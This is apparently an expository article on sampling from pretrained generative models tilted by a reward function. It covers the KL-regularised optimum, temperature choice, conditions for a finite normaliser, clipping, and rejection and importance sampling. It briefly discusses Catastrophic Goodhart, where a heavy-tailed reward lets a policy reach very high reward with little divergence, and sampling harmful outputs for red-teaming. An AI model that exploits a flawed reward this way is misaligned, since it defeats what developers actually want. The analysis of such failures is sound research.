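# Sampling from pretrained generative models tilted by a reward function

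## Generative models, reward functions and the tilted distribution

A generative model is a program that produces random outputs, such as texts, images or molecules. It learns from a large collection of examples which outputs should be common and which rare. Reward tilting changes these probabilities after training. A second program, the reward function, assigns each finished output a number. Tilting multiplies the output's probability by a factor that grows with this number, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The practical problem is to sample from the resulting tilted distribution using only the original model and the reward function.

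*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) mentions using tilting to generate images that match a text prompt more closely, molecules that bind more strongly to a target protein, and more stable proteins. In each case, a good general model already exists, and the goal is to shift its outputs toward higher reward without losing the realism it learned from data.

### Two generators that work in steps

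We call the pretrained model the base model and write $p(x)$ for the probability it gives to an output $x$ (or the probability density, if $x$ is continuous). Two kinds of base model are relevant here, and both build an output gradually.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampling program draws one token with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

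$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Such a model is called autoregressive. Every probability is conditioned on the prompt, which the formulas omit for brevity. Each prompt has its own $p$, and so its own tilted distribution.

A diffusion model treats the whole output at once, for instance as a long vector of pixel values, and makes it out of noise. The construction starts from the opposite process, which destroys data. Take a clean example $X_0$ and blend it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

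$$X_t = \alpha_t X_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon.$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to $T$, the signal level $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 and the noise level $\sigma_t$ rises, so $X_T$ is close to pure noise, which a computer can sample directly. We write $p_t$ for the density of $X_t$.

To run this process backwards, the sampler needs the score, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, the direction in which the logarithm of the noised density rises fastest. Nobody has a formula for the score of natural images, but a network can learn it from an identity:

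$$\sigma_t^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x) = \alpha_t\, m_t(x) - x.$$

Here $m_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[X_0 \mid X_t = x]$ is the best least-squares guess of the clean example given the noisy one, so a network that learns to remove noise also learns the score. For example, if the data are $-1$ and $+1$ in equal proportion, the best guess is $\tanh(\alpha_t x/\sigma_t^2)$. When the noise is heavy, this is close to 0 and the score pulls every point towards the middle. When the noise is light, it is close to $-1$ or $+1$ and the score pulls each point towards the nearer value.

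Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, set out the two ways of turning the score into samples. In continuous time the noising process follows a stochastic differential equation,

$$dX_t = f(t) X_t\, dt + g(t)\, dW_t,$$

in which the first term is a steady drift and $dW_t$ stands for a stream of small independent shocks. A theorem on time reversal, which Anderson published in 1982, shows that the same process seen backwards also follows such an equation. With $s = T - t$ as the reversed time, and $f$ and $g$ taken at $T-s$, it reads

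$$dY_s = \left[-f\, Y_s + g^2\, \nabla \log p_{T-s}(Y_s)\right] ds + g\, d\overline{W}_s.$$

Start $Y_0$ from noise, follow the equation to $s = T$, and the result is a sample of the data. The deterministic version drops the shocks and halves the score term:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t)\, x - \tfrac{1}{2} g(t)^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x),$$

which the sampler solves from $t = T$ down to 0. Individual paths look quite different under the two equations, smooth in one and jagged in the other, yet at every time $t$ the distribution of the points is the same. Between them lies a whole family with intermediate amounts of noise.

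A deterministic sampler's only randomness is in the starting noise, which therefore determines the output. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise throughout sampling, so a tilting method can change the odds at every step. Deterministic samplers tolerate larger steps, but they don't damp errors in the learned score. The noise added by stochastic samplers shrinks these errors but increases the error from the step size. Since no network learns the score perfectly, $p$ is best understood as the distribution of what the sampler actually produces, which is near the distribution of the training data but not equal to it.

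A language model's $p(x)$ is the product of its next-token probabilities over the text. A diffusion model provides the score at any noise level, but computing the density of a particular image also requires integrating along the deterministic flow.

### The tilted distribution

Let $r(x)$ be the reward of a finished output, with higher values for more wanted outputs, and let $\beta$ be a positive number, the temperature. Each output has the weight $w(x) = \exp(r(x)/\beta)$. The tilted distribution is

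$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\, w(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[w(x)].$$

The normalising constant $Z$ is the average weight of the base model's outputs, and it must be finite and positive for the tilted distribution to be defined. Dandapanthula and Boffi write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, and other papers absorb the temperature into the reward.

In a small example, a base model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 0.5$.

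| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Weight | Probability × weight | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.426 |
| Second | 0.09 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.315 |
| Third | 0.01 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.546 | 0.259 |
| Sum | 1 | | | $Z$ = 2.111 | 1 |

The mean reward rises from 0.11 to 0.83. The third answer becomes about 26 times as likely as before but is still the least likely, because its probability under the base model was so low. Tilting multiplies the base model's odds between two answers by the ratio of their weights, so the result is a compromise between the base model and the reward. An answer with base probability zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

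Temperature sets the terms of the compromise. At $\beta = 1$ the same three answers have tilted probabilities 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061, not far from where they began. At $\beta = 0.25$ the figures are 0.025, 0.138 and 0.837, and the third answer dominates. As $\beta$ grows without limit the tilt disappears, and as it shrinks towards zero all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. (Chat software often has a setting that is also called temperature. That one sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities at each step and involves no reward.)

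With three answers, the calculation fits in a table. But a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible versions, so nobody can compute $Z$ by summing over them. A sampler also can't apply the weight token by token, because the reward is defined only for finished text. The probability of the next token under $p^*$ depends on the average weight of all possible continuations, which is called the h-function. Most methods for sampling from a tilted distribution differ in how they compute, approximate or avoid the h-function.

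### Conditioning, inference and preference

Several tasks with separate literatures turn out to be this one task with different weights. The simplest is conditioning on an event. Let the weight be 1 for outputs in a permitted set $A$ and 0 for the rest. Then $Z$ is the probability $p(A)$, and $p^*(x) = p(x)/p(A)$ on the permitted set, which is the textbook definition of conditional probability. If the first of the three answers is forbidden, $Z$ is 0.10 and the other two have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, in the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as it normally would. (Their printed formula swaps the 1 and the 0; the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

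Bayesian inference replaces the sharp yes or no by a degree of fit. Here the base model is the prior, somebody has observed data $y$, and the weight of $x$ is the likelihood, meaning the probability of observing $y$ if $x$ were the truth. The tilted distribution is the posterior, and $Z$ is the overall probability of the observation. Restoring a damaged photograph is a problem of this sort. If the camera recorded $y = Mx$ plus Gaussian noise of size $\tau$, where the matrix $M$ describes the blur or the missing pixels, then up to a constant the log-likelihood is

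$$r(x) = -\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\, \lVert Mx - y \rVert^2,$$

and sampling from $p(x)\exp(r(x))$ produces plausible originals. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, place this problem, image inpainting and alignment with human preferences under the one formula. The same holds for classifier guidance, a way of steering a diffusion model towards a label such as "cat": its reward is the log-probability that a classifier gives to the label.

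In preference alignment, there is no observation of $x$. Developers collect human judgements of which of two texts is better, fit a reward function to them, and use $\exp(r/\beta)$ in place of the likelihood. The algebra is the same, but the result is no longer a posterior given an observation. In the photograph example, the camera noise fixes the weight, and only $\beta = 1$ gives the true posterior; $\beta = 0.5$ would count the same observation twice. For preferences, developers choose $\beta$ according to how far they trust the reward against the base model. The exponential is also a choice. Korbak and colleagues call it the standard way to turn a reward into a distribution and point out that there are others.

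Conversely, if the reward has a maximum $r_{\max}$, tilting by it is equivalent to conditioning on an event. The event is that a coin lands heads, where the probability of heads for output $x$ is $\exp((r(x) - r_{\max})/\beta)$. Conditioning on heads gives exactly $p^*$, because the constant $r_{\max}$ cancels when we normalize. For the three answers, the probabilities of heads are about 0.018, 0.135 and 1, and conditioning on heads gives the tilted probabilities in the table.

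*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adds three language-model tasks to the list: filling a gap in a text, searching for harmful outputs so that developers can train against them, and favouring solutions that a checking program is likely to accept. In each task, the target is a base model times a weight on the complete sequence. In the search for harmful outputs, the weight favours what an ordinary reward would penalise. A sampler that works for one of these tasks is at least a candidate for the others, though some weights can make sampling far harder than others do.

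### Three distances between distributions

Samplers rarely sample from $p^*$ exactly, so results about them usually bound how far their output distribution is from $p^*$. Three measures of this difference are common, given here for two distributions $q$ and $p$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log(q(x)/p(x))]$, is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from $q$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $q$ and $p$ assign to the same event. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move to turn $q$ into $p$.

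For the three answers, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the base is 0.917, and in the other direction it is 0.527, so the order of the arguments matters. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is infinite if $q$ gives positive probability to something that has probability zero under $p$. The total variation distance is 0.474, which is the amount by which tilting lowers the first answer's probability. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the answers' positions, and is about 1.02 if they are at the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line.

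Total variation and Wasserstein distance differ most when a sampler's outputs are close to correct but not exact. Suppose the correct output is always the same picture, and the sampler returns it with every pixel very slightly too bright. The total variation error is the maximum possible, because the sampler never produces the correct picture, but the Wasserstein error is tiny. Guarantees for diffusion models are therefore often stated in Wasserstein distance, as are those of Moitra and colleagues. Under stronger assumptions, such as a score that changes smoothly, guarantees for the underlying diffusion sampler also hold in total variation.

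### Where the idea comes from

Exponential reweighting is much older than machine learning. In statistical physics, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature, which is where $\beta$ gets its name. In 1932 the Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher applied exponential reweighting to insurance. He wanted the probability that a year's total claims would exceed a large amount $x$. The standard approximation, the Edgeworth expansion, was accurate near the mean of a distribution but poor in its tail. Esscher multiplied the density of the claims by $\exp(ct)$, where $t$ is the claim total, chose $c$ so that the new distribution had mean $x$, and applied the approximation to that distribution near $x$. In present terms, the reward is the claim total and $c$ is $1/\beta$.

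The transformation looked a little artificial. Fifty years later, Kremer gave actuaries a reason for it in *A Characterization of the Esscher-Transformation*, adapting a 1959 theorem of Kullback's. Of all distributions whose mean is at least $x$, the Esscher transform has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Tilting therefore achieves a given mean reward with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model. In the example with three answers, any distribution with the tilted mean reward of 0.83 must have a KL divergence of at least 0.917 from the base model.

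Doob (1957), in *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions*, applied the reweighting that Esscher had used on a single number to a process that unfolds in time. Doob took Brownian motion, the continuous random walk, and multiplied the probability density of moving from $\xi$ to $\eta$ by $h(\eta)/h(\xi)$, for a suitable positive function $h$. The next move of the resulting process still depends only on its present position, but for certain choices of $h$, almost every path from a given starting point converges to the same point on the boundary. This matters for step-by-step generators because it shows that adjusting each step of a process can impose a condition on its end.

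Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning, where a program learns actions that earn reward, derived the same formula in a different way. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, credits versions of it to Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step for whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability of yes to the exponential of the reward, much as in the coin example above. Conditioning on yes at every step makes each trajectory's probability proportional to its natural probability times the exponential of its total reward.

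This reading has a known weakness when the environment is random. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's random events as well as those of the actions, so an agent that plans this way takes excessive risks whenever some outcome has a very high reward. Levine modifies the method to prevent this. Sampling from a generative model avoids the problem because the sampler makes every random draw itself and can reweight them all. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also objects to Levine's framing as an account of reinforcement learning, which the paper defines as learning to control an unknown system. Tilting a pretrained model is a narrower task, since the model is already available to sample from.

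Korbak and colleagues applied the argument to language models. Developers were already training these models to maximise reward with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, and Korbak and colleagues showed that the optimum of this training is $p^*$, a Bayesian posterior with the original model as the prior. Without the penalty, the optimal model always produces the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In the three-answer case, it would always give the third answer. On their account, training the model and filtering its outputs both approximate this posterior, so either method can fail because the target poorly represents what people want or because the sampler approximates the target badly.

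## Writing down the target and checking that it exists

Korbak and colleagues show that the tilted distribution is the best possible model under a KL penalty. The proof takes a few lines and also gives the value of the optimum. It requires only that $Z$ be finite.

### The optimum of reward minus KL

For any distribution $q$ over outputs, let

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

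By definition $p(x)w(x) = Z p^*(x)$, and $r = \beta \log w$, so the reward equals $\beta \log Z + \beta \log(p^*(x)/p(x))$. Put this into $J$ and the base density cancels:

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} - \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $p^*$ is the unique maximiser and the maximum is $\beta \log Z$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result and the minimum-KL property of the Esscher transform from the same identity.

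Any other $q$ falls short of the maximum by $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*)$, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls the regret of $q$. For the three answers with $\beta = 0.5$, the maximum is $0.5 \log 2.111 = 0.374$. The base model scores 0.11, its mean reward. A model that always gives the third answer gets a reward of 2 but has a KL penalty of $0.5 \log 100 = 2.30$, so it scores $-0.30$, worse than the base model.

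### Choosing the temperature

The table shows the three answers as the tilt increases from none to the strongest possible. KL divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| $\beta$ | Mean reward | KL from base | Maximum, $\beta \log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\to \infty$ | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 3.67 | 0.89 |
| $\to 0$ | 2 | 4.61 | 2 |

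As $\beta$ grows, $\beta \log Z$ approaches the base model's mean reward, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the highest reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies what happens to the target distribution when several outputs share the highest reward, using rewards of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. With no KL penalty, every distribution over correct outputs is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer. As the penalty shrinks to zero, however, the optimal distribution approaches the base model conditioned on being correct. In Dymetman's toy example, the base model gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The limit gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

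At any positive $\beta$, some probability stays on wrong outputs. In this example it is $1/(1+e^{1/\beta})$, or 0.7% at $\beta = 0.2$. So the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to its $\beta \to 0$ limit is infinite at every positive $\beta$, even though the total variation distance goes to zero as $\beta \to 0$.

The number $\beta$ means little by itself. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and adding a constant to them has no effect. A target for the mean reward is easier to interpret. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the base model is correct with probability $a$ and the developer wants a success rate $\mu$, then

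$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

For a success rate of 90%, Dymetman computes $\beta = 0.23$ when $a = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.45$ when $a = 0.5$. These tilts have KL divergences of 1.76 and 0.37 nats from the pretrained model. When $a$ is 0.9, no tilt is needed and $\beta$ is infinite. A language model's $a$ varies by prompt, so a single $\beta$ gives hard and easy prompts very different success rates.

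Other bounded rewards have no such formula, but the one-to-one link remains. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $1/\beta$ is the mean reward under $p^*$, and the second derivative is the variance of the reward. The mean reward and the KL divergence therefore both rise as $\beta$ falls. A developer with a KL budget can find the right $\beta$ by bisection. For the three answers, a budget of 2 nats gives $\beta \approx 0.37$ and a mean reward of 1.30.

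One batch of base-model outputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is enough to try many temperatures, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r] \approx \frac{\sum_i r(x_i)\, e^{r(x_i)/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r(x_i)/\beta}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r]}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

These estimates become unreliable when a few rare outputs carry most of the weight. At $\beta = 0.25$ the third answer has 84% of the tilted probability, but a batch of 100 draws misses it 37% of the time.

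### Penalising the distance moved

KL divergence compares probabilities output by output and ignores how far apart two outputs are. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, replace it with the squared Wasserstein distance, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \gamma\, W_2^2(q, p),$$

where $\gamma$ is the price of a unit of squared distance. Since $W_2^2$ is the lowest average cost of carrying base samples to their new positions, the problem splits into a separate one for each sample. A sample at $y$ moves to

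$$T(y) = \arg\max_x \left\{ r(x) - \gamma \lVert x - y \rVert^2 \right\},$$

and the optimal distribution is that of $T(y)$ when $y$ comes from the base model.

Their example has a base distribution on the line with two equal Gaussian modes at $-2$ and $2$, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward $-0.15(x-2)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.15$, setting the derivative to zero gives $(x - 2) + (x - y) = 0$, so $T(y) = 1 + y/2$. A sample at 2 stays there, and a sample at $-2$ moves to 0. The KL version with $\beta = 1$ instead multiplies the density by $e^{r(x)}$, and the result can be computed exactly for Gaussian modes.

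| Distribution | Left mode | Right mode | Standard deviation of each | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50%, at $-2$ | 50%, at 2 | 0.70 | $-1.27$ |
| KL, $\beta = 1$ | 11%, at $-1.49$ | 89%, at 2 | 0.65 | $-0.26$ |
| Wasserstein, $\gamma = 0.15$ | 50%, at 0 | 50%, at 2 | 0.35 | $-0.32$ |

The two mean rewards are close, but the samples are quite different. KL alignment removes most of the samples from the left mode. That mode's centre also shifts slightly because its right-hand side gains weight. Wasserstein alignment keeps half the samples in each mode but moves one mode to 0. Only about 3% of base samples lie within 0.7 of 0, compared with 48% after alignment. If the two modes were cats and dogs, KL alignment would produce mostly dogs, and Wasserstein alignment might produce something between the two.

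The choice between reweighting samples with a KL penalty and moving them depends on the task. Restoring a photograph calls for KL because the target is a Bayesian posterior, which is a reweighting of the prior. Moving samples makes more sense when small changes keep an output realistic, as when an image needs slightly better lighting. The choice also affects which rewards an algorithm can handle efficiently.

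Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, also point out that KL tilting leaves the base model's relative probabilities unchanged among outputs with the same reward. Their method instead moves samples, and it penalizes the effort of steering the model's deterministic flow away from its usual path. They don't use plain Wasserstein distance from $p$ because the resulting map would have to run as a second stage after the base model. In text-to-image experiments, their method matched the reward of other fine-tuning methods with up to 280 times less training compute. Much of that reduction comes from a fast sampler that jumps along the flow in a few steps, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the new target.

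### Sharpening or flattening the base model

The standard target takes the base probabilities as they are. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add an exponent $\alpha$:

$$p^*_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha \exp(r(x)/\beta).$$

(They write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) An exponent $\alpha$ above 1 sharpens the base model, one between 0 and 1 flattens it, and at $\alpha = 0$ the target depends only on the reward. Ordinary tilting with the reward $r(x) + \beta(\alpha - 1)\log p(x)$ gives the same target, so any sampler for the standard problem applies if it can compute $p(x)$. For the three answers at $\beta = 0.5$, the target probabilities are 0.925, 0.068 and 0.006 with $\alpha = 2$, and 0.110, 0.257 and 0.633 with $\alpha = 1/2$.

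For text, the exponent applies to the probability of the whole sequence. Applying it token by token, as the temperature setting in chat software does, generally gives a different distribution.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, using the model LLaVA-1.5-7B and an artificial reward that favoured the wrong answer at a controlled rate. Each question had at most five possible answers, so they could sample the target exactly. They fitted $\alpha$ and $1/\beta$ on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. The best $\alpha$ was close to zero when the reward was nearly always right. It was larger when the reward was moderately accurate, so the base model's confidence counted for more. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, the best $1/\beta$ was negative, because an answer that such a reward favoured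 was probably wrong. The setting favours the method, because exact sampling is impossible for long texts and fitting $\alpha$ and $1/\beta$ requires questions with known answers.

### When Z is finite

These formulas all assume that $Z$ is finite and positive. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states the finiteness condition separately for each prompt.

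$Z$ is zero only under a hard constraint that the base model satisfies with probability zero, such as requiring certain pixels of a continuous-valued image to equal given numbers exactly. Allowing for a little measurement noise, as in the photograph problem, makes $Z$ positive.

$Z$ is always finite when the reward is bounded, because if $m \le r(x) \le M$, then $Z$ lies between $e^{m/\beta}$ and $e^{M/\beta}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) states that tilting changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ in either direction. An upper bound on the reward is enough, so $-0.15(x-2)^2$ gives a finite $Z$ for every base distribution.

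Tempering can break this guarantee. The Cauchy density falls like $1/x^2$, so its square root falls like $1/|x|$ and has an infinite integral, even with a constant reward.

A continuous reward also passes if the base model's outputs all lie in a bounded region, because a continuous function is bounded on a closed and bounded set. Moitra and colleagues assume bounded support in their work on quadratic rewards, partly for this reason. Pixel values with a fixed range satisfy the assumption. Without continuity, a reward can fail even on a bounded region. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, for example, the reward $-\log|x|$ goes to infinity at zero and passes only for $\beta > 1$.

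On unbounded spaces the answer depends on how fast the reward's upper tail falls under the base model. $Z$ is the moment-generating function of the reward, evaluated at $1/\beta$. The weight grows like $e^{s/\beta}$ as the reward $s$ rises, so the probability of a reward above $s$ has to fall faster than $e^{-s/\beta}$, near enough. For a Gaussian base with mean zero and reward $cx^2$,

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \int \exp\left(\frac{c x^2}{\beta} - \frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) dx,$$

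which is finite only if $c/\beta < 1/(2\sigma^2)$. The tilted distribution is then a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2/(1 - 2c\sigma^2/\beta)$. With $\sigma = c = 1$, the variance is 2 at $\beta = 4$ and 11 at $\beta = 2.2$. At $\beta = 2$ the weight exactly cancels the Gaussian's decay, and the would-be density is flat over the whole line.

| Base distribution | Reward | $Z$ is finite when | Value of $Z$ |
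|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance $\sigma^2$ | $cx$ | always | $\exp(c^2\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$ |
| Gaussian, variance $\sigma^2$ | $cx^2$, $c > 0$ | $\beta > 2c\sigma^2$ | $(1 - 2c\sigma^2/\beta)^{-1/2}$ |
| Gaussian, variance $\sigma^2$ | $cx^3$, $c \neq 0$ | never | infinite |
| Laplace, scale $b$ | $cx$ | $\beta > \lvert c\rvert b$ | $(1 - b^2c^2/\beta^2)^{-1}$ |
| Student's $t$ | $cx$, $c \neq 0$ | never | infinite |

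The Laplace density falls like $e^{-|x|/b}$, so a steep enough linear reward cancels the decay and leaves a target that can't be normalized, as a large enough quadratic reward does for a Gaussian. Student's $t$ falls as a power of $x$, so the weight $e^{\lambda x}$ has an infinite average under it for every $\lambda \neq 0$.

When $Z$ is infinite, $J$ has no maximum. In the Gaussian case, widening $q$ without limit raises the reward faster than the penalty. A large enough $\beta$ ensures a maximum there, but not when the reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some distribution has an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Their construction raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds about $c$ or more to the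 mean, and the KL divergence approaches zero for suitable large $t$. If rewards above $t$ have probability $1/t^2$, then $c = 10$ and $t = 10^6$ add at least 10 to the mean reward with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

There are finitely many texts within a given length limit, so $Z$ is finite for any reward that gives each text a finite number. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward can still behave as if it were heavy-tailed over the range that matters. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. However, samples provide little evidence about the most extreme rewards.

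A single average of sampled weights can't show whether $Z$ is finite, because the average is finite either way. An average that keeps growing with the sample size suggests that $Z$ is infinite. With a standard Gaussian base, $r = x^2$ and $\beta = 1$, the largest of a thousand draws typically adds about 50 to the average, and the largest of a million adds about 25,000. Developers can also plot the logarithm of the fraction of rewards above $s$ against $s$. If the slope in the tail is shallower than $-1/\beta$, the target probably doesn't exist. A finite $Z$ is necessary, but the h-transform also needs further bounds.

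### Outputs with zero base probability

If the base model gives an event $A$ probability zero, so does every tilt of it, because

$$p^*(A) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in A\}]}{Z} = 0.$$

The KL penalty also rules out outputs that the base model never produces, because any distribution that gives them positive probability would have an infinite penalty. Wasserstein alignment, however, can move samples to such outputs.

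Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but sampling software often does. Many programs discard all but the most likely next tokens, and $p$ is then the distribution that remains. A correct solution that begins with a discarded token still has probability zero after tilting, at every temperature. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, tilting multiplies a probability by at most $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, so an output with base probability $10^{-9}$ stays below 0.003%.

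### Clipping and bounded transforms

If the test fails, the simplest repair is to clip the reward, replacing $r$ with $\min(r, M)$. This doesn't change the odds between outputs with rewards below $M$, but it gives all outputs with rewards above $M$ the same weight, so the odds between them are the same as under the base model. For the three answers at $\beta = 0.5$, clipping at 1 gives probabilities of 0.549, 0.406 and 0.045, and the second answer is nine times as likely as the third, as it was under the base model.

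When the original target exists, clipping approximates it with a total variation error no larger than the probability that the target gives to rewards above $M$. When it doesn't exist, the clip level largely determines the result. For a standard Gaussian with $r = x^2$ and $\beta = 1$, clipping at $M = 4$ puts 40% of the probability beyond $|x| = 2$. Clipping at $M = 9$ puts 44% beyond $|x| = 3$, where the base model has 0.3%. Raising $M$ keeps pushing the samples further out, so developers should choose $M$ as the reward beyond which they no longer care about, or trust, further gains. Cutting off the base distribution at some radius has a similar flaw, because the samples pile up at the edge.

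Unlike clipping, a smooth bounded transform such as $M\tanh(r/M)$ keeps the order of all outputs, but it also shrinks differences between rewards below $M$. With $M = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the weight of the third answer relative to the second falls from 7.4 to 3.3. The transform has to act on each output's reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the average reward instead doesn't solve the problem, because rare outputs with enormous rewards can still raise that average with almost no increase in KL divergence.

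Developers can also keep the reward and change the weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers weights that grow linearly with the reward, including $w = r$ for rewards that are never negative. With $w = r$, $Z$ is the mean reward, which is finite for many heavy-tailed distributions whose exponential average is not. This weight favors the best outputs much less strongly than an exponential weight does, because doubling the reward only doubles the weight. Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty also gives linear weights, but sets them to zero when the reward is below a threshold.

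## Generating complete outputs and filtering them

The simplest samplers generate complete outputs from the base model, compute their rewards, and choose which to keep. They don't need the probability $p(x)$, the score or the h-function, so they work for text, images and molecules, even when a developer can access the model only through a paid API.

### Rejection sampling

Let $M$ be a number at least as large as every weight $w(x)$. The sampler draws $x$ from the base model and accepts it with probability $w(x)/M$. Otherwise it discards $x$ and draws again.

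The accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. A single draw produces $x$ and accepts it with probability $p(x)w(x)/M$. Summing over all $x$ gives a total acceptance probability of $Z/M$, so

$$P(x \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(x)w(x)/M}{Z/M} = p^*(x).$$

$M$ cancels, and the sampler does not need the value of $Z$. Each draw succeeds independently with probability $Z/M$, so the expected number of draws until one succeeds is $M/Z$. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace the method to von Neumann in 1951 and show that $n$ draws all fail with probability at most $e^{-nZ/M}$.

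For the three answers at $\beta = 0.5$, the highest reward is 2, so $M = e^4 = 54.6$, and the acceptance probabilities are the probabilities of heads in the earlier coin example. The sampler needs $54.6/2.111 \approx 26$ draws on average to accept one, and 117 draws for a 99% chance of at least one acceptance. With the smallest valid $M$, $M/Z$ is also the largest factor by which tilting raises any output's probability. Here the third answer's probability rises by this factor, from 0.01 to 0.259.

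The highest reward is usually unknown. If the only known bound is 3, then $M = e^6$ and the expected number of draws rises to about 190, without improving the samples. A bound that is too high by $\delta$ multiplies the expected number of draws by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which grows as the tilt gets stronger. At $\beta = 0.25$, a bound of 2 requires about 84 draws on average, and a bound of 3 requires about 4,570.

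If rewards are known only to lie between $-B$ and $B$, the expected number of draws is at most $e^{2B/\beta}$. For $B = 1$, this bound is about 55 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 500 million at $\beta = 0.1$. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, find the same factor when rejection sampling is applied at each generation step, and conclude that this approach is infeasible for strong tilts.

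Setting $M$ too low reduces the number of draws but changes the target. An output with $w(x) > M$ would need an acceptance probability above 1, but the sampler can accept it with probability at most 1, which has the same effect as clipping the reward at $\beta \log M$. With $M = e^2$, the three-answer sampler needs 4.5 draws per output, but it samples the clipped target from the earlier example. A program that sets $M$ to the largest weight seen so far makes this error without warning until a larger weight turns up.

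### Importance resampling and effective sample size

Importance resampling fixes the number of draws in advance and needs no bound. The sampler draws $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the base model and gives each one the share

$$W_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)}.$$

It then returns one output $x_i$ at random, with probability equal to its share $W_i$. The earlier estimate of the mean reward used the same shares, and $\sum_i W_i f(x_i)$ estimates the average of any other function $f$ under the target distribution.

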